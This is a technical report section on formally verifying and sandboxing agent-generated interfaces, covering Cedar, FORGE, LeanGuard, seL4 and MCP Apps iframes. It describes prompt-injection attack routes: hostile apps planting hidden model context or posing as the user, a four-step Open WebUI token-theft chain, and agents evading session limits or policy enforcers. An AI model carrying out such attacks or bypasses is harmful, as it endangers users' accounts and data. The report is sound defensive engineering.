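With a declared vocabulary, the proof can replace the model with an arbitrary choice among all valid messages, including those no sensible model would send. Let V be the set of valid messages, S the set of acceptable effects, and qᵢ the host's state after message mᵢ. The claim to prove is that

effects(mᵢ, qᵢ₋₁) ⊆ S for every i and every sequence m₁, m₂, … of messages in V.

The proof treats the user's clicks as additional inputs that can arrive in any order. Only the validator, the policy and the host's response need analysis. CaMeL's security argument treats the model that reads untrusted data in much the same way.

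Formal verification works best when the agent has a small vocabulary, because someone has to describe what each message can do. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents' tool calls. In one set of attack tests, 13 per cent of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, so it had to refuse them whether or not they were harmful.

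### A booking app, checked exhaustively

Suppose a booking app's catalog has three functions. The agent can set a date, ask the host to show that date to the user for review, and confirm the booking. The app must book only a date that the user has reviewed. The host's developers write:

```python
class Booking:
    date = None
    reviewed = False

    def set_date(self, d):
        self.date = d

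    def review(self):
        if self.date is not None and user_accepts(self.date):
            self.reviewed = True

    def confirm(self):
        if self.reviewed:
            book(self.date)
```

The function user_accepts shows the date in a part of the screen where the agent can't draw, and waits for the user's answer.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. To express the rule here, the developers add a variable called seen, which records the date the user last accepted. The app itself never uses it. With two possible dates, A and B, the checker starts from the empty form, tries every message, and does the same from each new state. It finds seven states. In two of them, reviewed is true although the stored date is not the one the user saw. The shortest route to a wrong booking takes four messages:

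| Message | date | reviewed | seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| set_date(A) | A | false | none |
| review | A | true | A |
| set_date(B) | B | true | A |
| confirm | B, which the app books | true | A |

Each of these messages is valid, so a schema check would accept them all. A prompt injection could cause the sequence, but so could an agent that fails to request a second review after the user changes plans.

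The developers can fix this by making set_date also set reviewed to false. The checker then finds nine states, none of which breaks the rule. With n dates, the fixed app has (n + 1)² states. For the 365 dates in a year, that is 133,956 states, which a computer can still check quickly.

An invariant proves the rule for any number of dates. It is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every message:

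if reviewed is true, then date = seen.

- At the start, reviewed is false, so the statement holds.
- set_date makes reviewed false, so the statement holds afterwards.
- If the user accepts a review, seen becomes the current date and reviewed becomes true, so the two dates match.
- confirm changes none of the three variables.

`confirm` books only when `reviewed` is true, so it can book only the date the user last accepted. A proof of the same invariant fails for the original code at `set_date`, where the bug was.

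The proof is correct for its model, but the model assumes that a review happens in an instant. In a real host, the user may look at the screen for several seconds. If the agent sends set_date(B) while the screen shows A, the host clears the flag, then sets it to true when the user accepts, even though the stored date is now B. A model that treats opening and accepting the review as separate steps would reveal this sequence. As with a payee that changes during an approval, the host should book the date it displayed.

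### Reading the message

This reasoning applies only if the host's parser reads messages correctly. EverParse, a Microsoft Research project, generates a C parser from a description of a message format, along with a machine-checked proof that the parser never reads outside the message's memory and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. For suitable formats, the proof also shows that no two messages encode the same value. Microsoft uses EverParse parsers to check network packets in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines.

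These guarantees assume that the description is right and that the proof tools and the C compiler work. EverParse was built for binary formats, whereas A2UI sends JSON. In 2025 its developers extended the approach to CBOR, a binary relative of JSON, and to CDDL, a schema language for CBOR. An agent protocol that used CBOR could have a verified parser and schema check, which would rule out the disagreements over duplicate keys that affect JSON. The host would still need other code to interpret the web addresses and Markdown inside the strings.

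### A policy language that software can analyse

After reading a message, the host has to decide whether to act on it. If the decision is spread through ordinary application code, an auditor has to read the whole application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a small language for writing such decisions separately. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar and uses it in its own products. A bank's rules for its payment function might be:

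```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 };
```

The first rule lets users pay anyone on their own payee list, and the second blocks any payment above $100. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

Cedar has no general loops, and its rules can't change anything, so a program can translate them into logical formulas for a solver, which can then compare two versions of a policy over every possible request. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, the developers of a to-do list app combine two rules into one. The solver finds an intern who could list their own to-do lists under the old rules but not under the new ones. Such questions took an average of 75 milliseconds to encode and solve. A bank could use the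 same method to check that a change to its payment rules grants no new permissions.

#### What the Cedar proofs cover

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS's developers wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They proved that Cedar refuses requests by default, that it refuses any request that satisfies a forbid rule, that the order of the rules doesn't change the decision, and that every evaluation finishes.

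They also proved a property of Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a schema before anyone uses them. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it on requests that fit the schema never causes a type error. This affects security because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. If the bank's developers misspelt `context.amount` in the forbid rule, Cedar would skip the rule and allow a payment of any size. The validator would catch that mistake but not an arithmetic overflow, which isn't a type error, so developers should be careful about calculations in forbid rules.

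Applications run a separate Rust implementation of Cedar, which is about nine times as long as the Lean model. Nobody has proved that the two agree. Instead, AWS runs both on millions of randomly generated policies and requests every day and compares their answers.

The solver-based analysis needs its own proof, since a mistake in the translation could make a dangerous policy look safe. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof for five kinds of analysis, whereas earlier work had only a proof on paper for part of the language. If the solver is correct, the analysis never misses a violation and never reports a false one. The models took 158 hours and the proofs 505, and the proofs caught subtle bugs. As with Cedar itself, AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it against the verified one. A demonstration tool built on the verified version found possible mistakes in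 the published policies of three of eight example applications.

#### Cedar in Amazon's agent products

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could use Cedar to control agents' tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the customer's rules. According to the AWS security blog, the gateway blocks every request unless a rule allows it.

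Customers can also describe a rule in plain English. AWS's software drafts the Cedar version, checks it against the tools' schemas, and uses automated reasoning to look for problems. These checks can find a rule that never applies but can't prove that a rule means what the customer intended. Suppose a manager writes "refunds over $100 need approval," meaning each customer's total. A rule that checks each refund separately is valid and consistent but leaves the total unlimited, as the limit on single purchases did. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

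### Rules about earlier actions

The booking rule depends on what happened earlier, but Cedar evaluates each request separately. The host could keep the history and pass Cedar the reviewed flag as data, but then the code that maintains the flag needs its own proof. InfoQ (2026) reports that many of the rules companies want for agents concern sequences, such as getting approval before acting or staying under a running total.

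AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds such conditions to Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the sale within the past hour. The approval must name the same stock and the same number of shares, so approval for ten shares doesn't authorise a sale of a thousand. But the rule as written would let the agent repeat the sale until the hour is over, because the approval still matches. The policy's author would need to add a limit on the number of sales.

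Dogwood's limits apply only within a session, and the caller supplies the session ID. An agent that could choose a new ID would restart its count at zero, so code outside the agent should assign the ID. Cedar's published proofs don't cover the session history that Dogwood adds.

#### Tracing what influenced an action

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which seems to be a later name for a system called PCAS. It records every message, tool call and result, and which earlier events could have influenced each one. Rules are in Datalog, a database language that can follow such chains to any length. A rule against leaking private files might look like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

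```
hostile(E) :- outside_text(E).
hostile(E) :- depends_on(E, F), hostile(F).
private(E) :- private_file(E).
private(E) :- depends_on(E, F), private(F).
deny(E)    :- external_email(E), hostile(E), private(E).
```

If the agent reads a vendor's document and then a confidential file, any email it writes afterwards carries the labels of both, and FORGE blocks the email if the recipient is outside the company. Like other systems that track labels, FORGE would block that email even if its contents were harmless.

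Datalog evaluation always finishes with a single answer, so FORGE can always reach a decision. FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are right. This guarantee follows from FORGE's design, not from a machine-checked proof of its code. An agent whose code opens a raw network connection could bypass FORGE. Policies can also call outside functions, including machine-learning classifiers, and a rule that uses a classifier is no more reliable than the classifier.

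On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to an agent that already had a simple defence, which was to repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results. With a policy that checks where each argument came from, the attack success rate fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, and the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. When they ran FIDES's stricter policy in FORGE, the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of tasks, so the choice of policy greatly affected task completion even with the same enforcement software. Rules can also help an agent complete tasks. In simulated airline customer service, task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, as FORGE explained each refusal and let the agent try again.

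#### A checker with a machine-checked proof

LeanGuard, the checker from Sankar and colleagues, goes further than FORGE in proving its own decisions correct. Its rules can require that an event happened earlier, that a condition held at the previous relevant event, or that a condition has held ever since some event. This makes it easy to state the booking rule that the user must have accepted this date and nobody has changed it since.

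The developers gave these rules a separate definition in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They proved in Lean that LeanGuard's decision matches that definition for every policy and history. Lean checks the proof when developers build the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for it. If the data for a rule is missing or malformed, LeanGuard refuses the action, whereas Cedar would skip the rule.

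Like CXI, LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets it be used only once. The confirmation also covers the details the user saw. LeanGuard records an action before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat it while the result of the first attempt is unknown. These rules would prevent both the late change in the booking app and the repeated share sale.

The researchers tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections.

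| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard with explanations of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct injections that succeeded on DTap | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded on DTap | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, agents without a guard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with LeanGuard made none. The zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard blocks calls using the same policy that defines a violation. As a more independent measure, a language model judged each conversation against the benchmark's original written rules. It found violations in 9.7 per cent of conversations without a guard and 6.5 per cent with LeanGuard. Some of the cases with LeanGuard were the judge's mistakes, but others broke rules that nobody had formalised.

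Utility fell sharply on DTap because the researchers gave the agent permission to read but not to change anything, so most tasks that required a change failed. In the telecom setting, where tasks rarely need changes, utility stayed at 75 per cent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. LeanGuard also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user, so attacks in customer service and travel that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time.

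LeanGuard also includes a search for the nearest permitted version of a refused call. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, usually by redirecting a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the new call is allowed, but not that the user wants it. The search ran on recorded conversations, so it hasn't yet helped a working agent.

### Drawing the interface

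No project appears to have published a renderer for agent interfaces that is verified end to end, from the incoming message to what the user sees. Recent research on verifying agents mostly concerns tool calls. Older work on browsers shows which parts of the problem are manageable.

Quark, a 2012 research browser from the University of California, San Diego, puts a kernel between web pages and the rest of the computer. Each tab runs WebKit, a full browser engine, in a sandbox, and has to go through the kernel to reach the network, the screen or stored cookies. The researchers verified the kernel, which has fewer than a thousand lines, and left WebKit's roughly one million lines out of the proof. They proved that, if the sandbox works, tabs can't interfere with one another, each site's cookies stay with that site, and the address bar shows the current tab's true address.

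A host could divide its own code in the same way, verifying the few hundred lines that draw the payment confirmation and the name on each agent's border, and running the general renderer in a sandbox. A bug in the renderer could then produce a false message inside the agent's area but couldn't alter the confirmation. That guarantee wouldn't require a proof of the renderer, though the host would have to prevent the renderer from accessing the code that makes payments.

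Even correct drawing code can push an important detail off the screen. VizAssert, a 2018 tool from researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere, checks a web page's layout across a range of window and font sizes. The researchers wrote 14 formal rules based on accessibility guidelines, which require, for example, that text is large enough and buttons are visible. On 62 professionally designed pages, VizAssert found 64 errors and raised 13 false alarms. A similar tool could show that the amount on a payment panel is always visible next to the button. VizAssert's results apply to a mathematical model of browser layout that covers only part of CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, so a browser that departs from the model could still hide the amount.

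### Isolation below the application

The renderer and the payment code stay separate only if the operating system enforces the separation. seL4 is a small kernel that controls access to memory and devices through capabilities. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as their specification requires. Later proofs showed that a program can read or change only what its capabilities permit, and extended the result to the compiled code on some processors.

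On seL4, a host could run the renderer and the payment service in separate compartments joined by one narrow channel. An attacker who took over the renderer couldn't read the payment service's memory, but could still send it any message the channel accepts. The payment service would therefore need its own checks, such as a table of payees and limits. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works, the startup code is correct and developers have set up the compartments properly. They don't rule out leaks through timing.

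Few hosts could use this design today, because most agent interfaces run in ordinary browsers or phone apps, on operating systems that nobody has verified as a whole. A proof about a booking app's logic is still useful on these systems, because an agent can exploit a logic error without special skill, while attacking the browser itself is usually much harder.

### Testing instead of proving

Most teams can't spend hundreds of hours on proofs, but they can test a renderer with generated messages. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. Property-based testing generates inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for each one. For an A2UI renderer, a test could generate valid messages, draw them in a real browser, click every button, and check that:

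- the page contacts only permitted servers;
- no script from a message runs;
- the number of components stays under the limit;
- the confirmation shows the same payee and amount that the host sends.

These tests exercise the actual renderer and browser, whereas a proof covers only a model. AWS's experience with Cedar suggests that the tests are worth the effort. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while writing proofs and 21 through random testing. Eight of the 21 came from tests of the policy parser and formatter, which had no Lean model.

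The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Purely random policies mostly exercised Cedar's error handling, so its developers built a generator that first creates a schema and then writes policies and requests to fit it. The flaws described earlier in this report also differ in how easily random inputs expose them. Picking four messages at random from set_date(A), set_date(B), review and confirm triggers the booking bug once in 128 runs on average. But a random string of printable characters begins with `javascript:`, in any mix of upper and lower case, about once in 5.6 × 10¹⁸ attempts, so a tester trying a million strings a second would wait about 176,000 years on average.

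Many fuzzers look for inputs that make the program take a new path, which often helps them guess special words the program checks for. That wouldn't have exposed the openUrl flaw, because the faulty code passed every address to the browser without examining it. The tester has to know that script addresses exist and include them in the generator.

A successful test also supports a weaker conclusion than a proof does. If a million messages drawn independently from a generator cause no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million messages from that generator would cause one. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't use the generator and needs only one message that works.

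### Where the proofs stop

The fixed booking app still has a bug. If the agent sends set_date(A), review, confirm and confirm again, the app books the same date twice. The invariant holds throughout because the user reviewed that date. The developers proved only that invariant, which doesn't limit the number of bookings. A model checker would find the second booking immediately if someone added a rule against it.

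Policies for real organisations contain many more rules, so omissions are more likely. LeanGuard's three customer-service policies have 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs can't detect mistakes made in drafting or correction. Reviewers can reduce the risk by using a solver to find surprising actions that a policy permits, or by testing the policy on past cases.

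A rule also fails if the host gives it false or incomplete facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied formal rules to recorded runs from two agent benchmarks and concluded that the value of such checking depends as much on what the records contain as on how expressive the rules are. For example, a rule about approved payees is useless if the log doesn't show who approved the payee. In LeanGuard's own tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its errors could create evidence of consent that the user never gave. The proof doesn't rule out these errors because it covers only how LeanGuard uses the evidence.

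Safe decisions don't ensure that the agent finishes its work either. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which software intercepted most individually unsafe actions, yet the agents often failed to complete their tasks safely. The survey also found no current method that is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the original rules without making the agent less useful.

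Misleading labels are a harder problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "misleading". A proof can show that a button for deleting an account always displays "Delete account", or that the amount on the screen equals the amount the host sends, but not that the person reads those words or understands their consequences. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved some unsafe requests even when they saw the clearest prompt, and a host could have formally verified every fact on it.

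## When is sandboxed code a better choice than a fixed vocabulary?

A catalog offers only what its developers thought to include. If a user asks to see a molecule in three dimensions and the catalog has only text, images and buttons, even a better model has no way to request the drawing. In *Macaron-V1* (2026), an August report on its family of open models, Mind Lab writes that "the schema's ceiling caps the model's ceiling". Mind Lab, which built an earlier system, Macaron-A2UI, on declared schemas, accepts that such interfaces are easy to check and audit. But it argues that a schema that helps a weak model produce a working form gets in the way of a strong one.

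### Ordinary code inside boundaries

In Mind Lab's alternative, UI4A, the model writes ordinary front-end code, with imports, components, state and functions. The components come from a curated registry or from common libraries, and the model can fall back on raw HTML and CSS when those aren't enough. Each user gesture becomes a record with four fields, shown here for the booking form:

| Field | What it records | Booking form |
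|---|---|---|
| Origin | The surface the gesture came from | The form |
| State | The data the gesture read | The chosen date |
| Execution | A local function or an event for the agent | An event |
| Visibility | What the model may see | The date, but not the phone number |

The runtime then runs the function, asks the user, or sends the event. A NoAI mark in the visibility field keeps data from the model, which would help keep passwords out of prompts. But the host has to set the mark itself, since a compromised agent would leave it off.

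The record protects the user only if the code has no other way to act. A script with the page's full authority could ignore the record and contact a server directly, so a lower layer, such as the browser's sandbox, has to confine it. The registry's protection also depends on the raw HTML fallback, because an attacker will try it first, even though an honest model may rarely need it.

On 48 internal test cases, UI4A needed about 672 output tokens and raw HTML about 1,224. That comparison leaves out schema-based systems, so it doesn't test the claim about the ceiling. Mind Lab's benchmark measures whether interfaces render, whether their controls work and whether they fit the screen, but not whether they resist attack. The objection is still sound in principle. Restrictions can prevent a lot of useful work, as CaMeL's did, and how much a catalog prevents depends on how often users need something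 outside it.

### Interfaces that arrive as web pages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In January, the project released MCP Apps (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an extension that lets a tool supply its own interface as HTML and JavaScript, which the host displays in a sandboxed iframe. Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and Visual Studio Code were the first hosts to support it, so a developer can write one interface for all of them. The extension's specification, *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), rejects a shared component library because no single library works in every host.

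In MCP Apps, unlike in UI4A, the code is written before any tool runs. A server declares its page as a template, and the results of tool calls arrive later as data. The host can therefore review the template when it connects to the server and store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the template does. But no reviewer can work out everything an arbitrary program might do. The specification also lets a template load scripts from domains the server declares, and those scripts can change without changing the hash, which covers only the template.

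### Why there are two iframes

By default, a sandboxed iframe can't run scripts and has an origin that matches no other page. The flag `allow-scripts` turns scripts on, and `allow-same-origin` lets the frame keep the origin of its URL. Using both flags is safe if that origin differs from the host page's. If the origins match, a script in the frame can access the host page and remove the sandbox.

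Web hosts usually put one iframe inside another. The outer frame, called the sandbox proxy, loads the app into the inner frame and relays messages. There are two ways to separate the app from the host:

- Under the MCP Apps specification, the proxy must be on a different origin from the host, and it gets both flags.
- In the design that A2UI recommends, the proxy shares the host's origin, and the inner frame must never get `allow-same-origin`.

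A developer can easily remove the isolation by mistake by copying the flags from the first design into the second. While reviewing a change to its own guide, the A2UI project found that one of its samples gave the inner frame `allow-same-origin`, which the guide forbids. A simplified example in Angular Architects' *Agentic UI with MCP Apps* loads an app from the host's own address with both flags. This is harmless in a demonstration with a trusted file, but not in a product that loads other people's apps. A2UI's guide also has a smaller inconsistency, since it includes `allow-popups` in the inner frame's permissions but then describes leaving that flag out as a defence against data leaks.

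### What the message channel lets back in

With correct isolation, an app has no access to the host's page, cookies or storage, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*. The script in the openUrl attack would have had no bank session to use. The host also applies a Content Security Policy that blocks connections to any domain the server hasn't declared. This helps if someone other than the operator compromises the app, but a malicious operator can declare its own domain. A frame can also navigate to an outside address with data attached. The policy on the app's own document doesn't stop that, so the page containing the frame has to limit where the frame can go.

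Most apps need to do more than draw, so the specification gives them a set of messages:

| Message | What the host does | What a hostile app could do |
|---|---|---|
| tools/call | Runs a tool on the app's server | Act with the user's access to that service |
| ui/message | Adds text to the conversation as the user | Give the agent instructions |
| ui/update-model-context | Passes text or data to the model on a later turn | Plant a prompt injection the user never sees |
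| ui/open-link | Opens a web address | Send data out in the address |
| ui/request-display-mode | May give the app the full screen | Draw a false sign-in page |

These messages are also a declared vocabulary. A host that uses a sandbox must still define what each message may do, but only for a handful of messages instead of a whole catalog.

For the second message, the specification advises hosts to keep the role "user" on text that the app wrote, and makes asking for the user's consent optional. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's message as trusted, so an app that can write that message breaks the main assumption behind their security. A host should label this text with the app's name and treat it as untrusted.

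Tool calls from an app can also bypass checks on the agent. Some tools are available only to the app, so a policy that covers only the model's calls will miss calls to those tools. AAIF's *Anthropic’s Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, a summary of a talk by two Anthropic engineers, recommends that apps that need a login use tool calls, which reuse the host's authentication. This keeps access tokens out of the frame, but code in the frame can still use the access they grant. The host can require approval for these calls.

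Isolation does little to stop an app from deceiving users. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that an app can display misleading content, and advise hosts to mark the frame's boundary clearly. But the specification also lets a server request no visible border, and lets the host share its colours and fonts so that the app blends in. The host decides both, and should keep the border for an unfamiliar server.

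### One wrong setting in Open WebUI

Open WebUI can connect to a terminal server, a machine where users and agents run commands and keep files. It previews HTML files from that machine in an iframe. NVD's *CVE-2026-70486 Detail* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that one kind of preview always had both sandbox flags, although the files came from Open WebUI's own origin. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026) explains how an attack would work:

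1. Someone with an ordinary account, or an agent they have manipulated, puts an HTML file containing a script on a terminal server the victim can reach.
2. A prompt injection or a persuasive message leads to a display_file call in the victim's chat.
3. The preview opens without a click, and the script reads the victim's session token from the surrounding page's storage.
4. The script sends the token to the attacker, who takes over the account.

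If the victim is an administrator, the attacker may also be able to run code on the server. The flaw affected only installations with a terminal server, which Open WebUI doesn't set up by default. A restrictive Content Security Policy on the terminal's files would also have stopped the attack.

Open WebUI's developers already knew about the danger, because an older preview path added a policy to the page and left `allow-same-origin` off unless the user turned it on. The newer path ignored that setting. Version 0.11.0 fixed this, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87995* (2026) describes the same mistake in a separate preview for pages running on the terminal's ports. That one was not fixed until 0.11.1. A host can avoid this mistake by creating every frame with the same function. It should also run an automated test in which a script inside each frame tries to read the host's page.

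The openUrl flaw in A2UI's library gave an attacker much the same prize, a script running in the host's origin.

| | Declared component | Sandboxed app |
|---|---|---|
| Host code that must be right | The validator, every component and function, and the event handlers | The frame's origin and flags, the content policy and the message handlers |
| How that code grows | With each catalog entry | With each kind of message, but not with each app |
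| What the attacker starts with | A valid message | A running program |
| Example of a failure | openUrl, after a click | Open WebUI's file preview, without a click |

A sandbox can require much less host code than a renderer. However, a program in a frame can try to exploit any flaw in the browser's script engine, while a declared message reaches only the parts of the browser that the renderer uses. Catalog flaws also vary more in severity than sandbox flaws. A component that accepts an oversized layout may freeze the page, but a frame with the wrong origin exposes the whole session.

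### Google's three combinations

Google describes three ways to use A2UI and MCP Apps together.

| Combination | Google's example | What protects the host |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server returns A2UI messages | A recipe form and card | The catalog and renderer |
| An A2UI component contains an MCP App | A Pong game with a native scoreboard | The catalog and renderer, plus the sandbox |
| An MCP App contains its own A2UI renderer | A text editor with generated controls | The sandbox |

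The first changes how messages travel but not what the host checks. The third works in hosts that don't support A2UI, and it keeps a renderer bug inside the frame. But the catalog gives the host no guarantee, because the app's developer chose it.

The third arrangement risks letting a model choose which tool a button calls. A2UI's example code uses the name of a button's event as the name of the tool that the app calls on the server. If a model chose that name, the button can call any tool the server offers to the app. Developers should instead write a short table that maps each permitted event to one tool.

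### An iframe inside the catalog

In the second arrangement, a component called McpApp wraps the iframe. The example schema in A2UI's guide allows any string in McpApp's `content` field, and the host loads that string as a web page, so every program passes the schema check. The set of valid messages is still well defined, but their possible effects now include everything sandboxed code can do and every message it can send. Adding this one component to the catalog therefore adds all the sandbox's risks, including the risk of a wrongly set flag.

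Because the page arrives inside the agent's message, the host may also have no template to review beforehand. The agent also supplies the `allowedTools` field, so the host should use it only to narrow its own list of permitted tools. The schema also allows `content` to be an object with an ID. A host could accept only that form and connect each ID to an app it has already reviewed.

The framed app can also affect the components around it. According to the guide, it can't access them directly, but it can share data with them. In the guide's project-board example, dragging a card inside the frame changes the surface's data model, which immediately updates counters outside the frame without involving the agent. If a payment panel took its amount from a path the app could write to, the app could change the amount. Payments should therefore stay on a separate surface with its own data.

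### Reviewing requests for new entries

Leaving out the iframe doesn't end the pressure for more freedom. Suppose a sales team wants extra detail in its chart labels. The quickest solution is a new field, `labelHtml`, that accepts any string. It would also satisfy every later request about labels, which makes it tempting. A reviewer could ask:

- What is the worst message the new entry would permit? Here, it could contain a script or an image address with customer data in it.
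- Would a fixed choice be enough? The agent could pick which columns a label shows, with no HTML at all.
- What can the entry combine with? In the earlier example of six functions that read private data and four that send data out, a fifth that sends adds six pairs to examine.
- Where may it appear, and which agents need it?
- Does anyone still use it? Logs can show which entries the host can remove.

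Software can flag any change that adds a function, a free-text field or a media address for human review, and let smaller changes, such as a new colour option, skip it. If a fixed choice can't meet the need, the request probably belongs in a sandboxed frame, so the native catalog can stay narrow.

### Choosing between them

A catalog is the better choice if most requests fit a few dozen stable components. Hosts can measure this by recording what agents tried to show and couldn't. Sheet music, document viewers and 3D models, all among the MCP Apps examples, would need so many special components that a sandbox makes more sense.

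When the agent belongs to a partner organisation, the choice depends on what the partner needs to show. The catalog is enough for collecting a date and a name, but a partner that wants its own design needs a frame on a separate origin. The frame should preferably use a fixed template, because a host can't review code that a model rewrites for every user. Either way, anything the user types into the partner's interface may reach the partner.

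Who controls the last step should depend on how much harm one wrong action could do. A framed app can prepare a payment and send the host a payee handle and an amount, but the host should check them and render the confirmation itself. A bank could show a partner's investment chart in a frame that can't call tools and offer transfers only through its own short list of functions.
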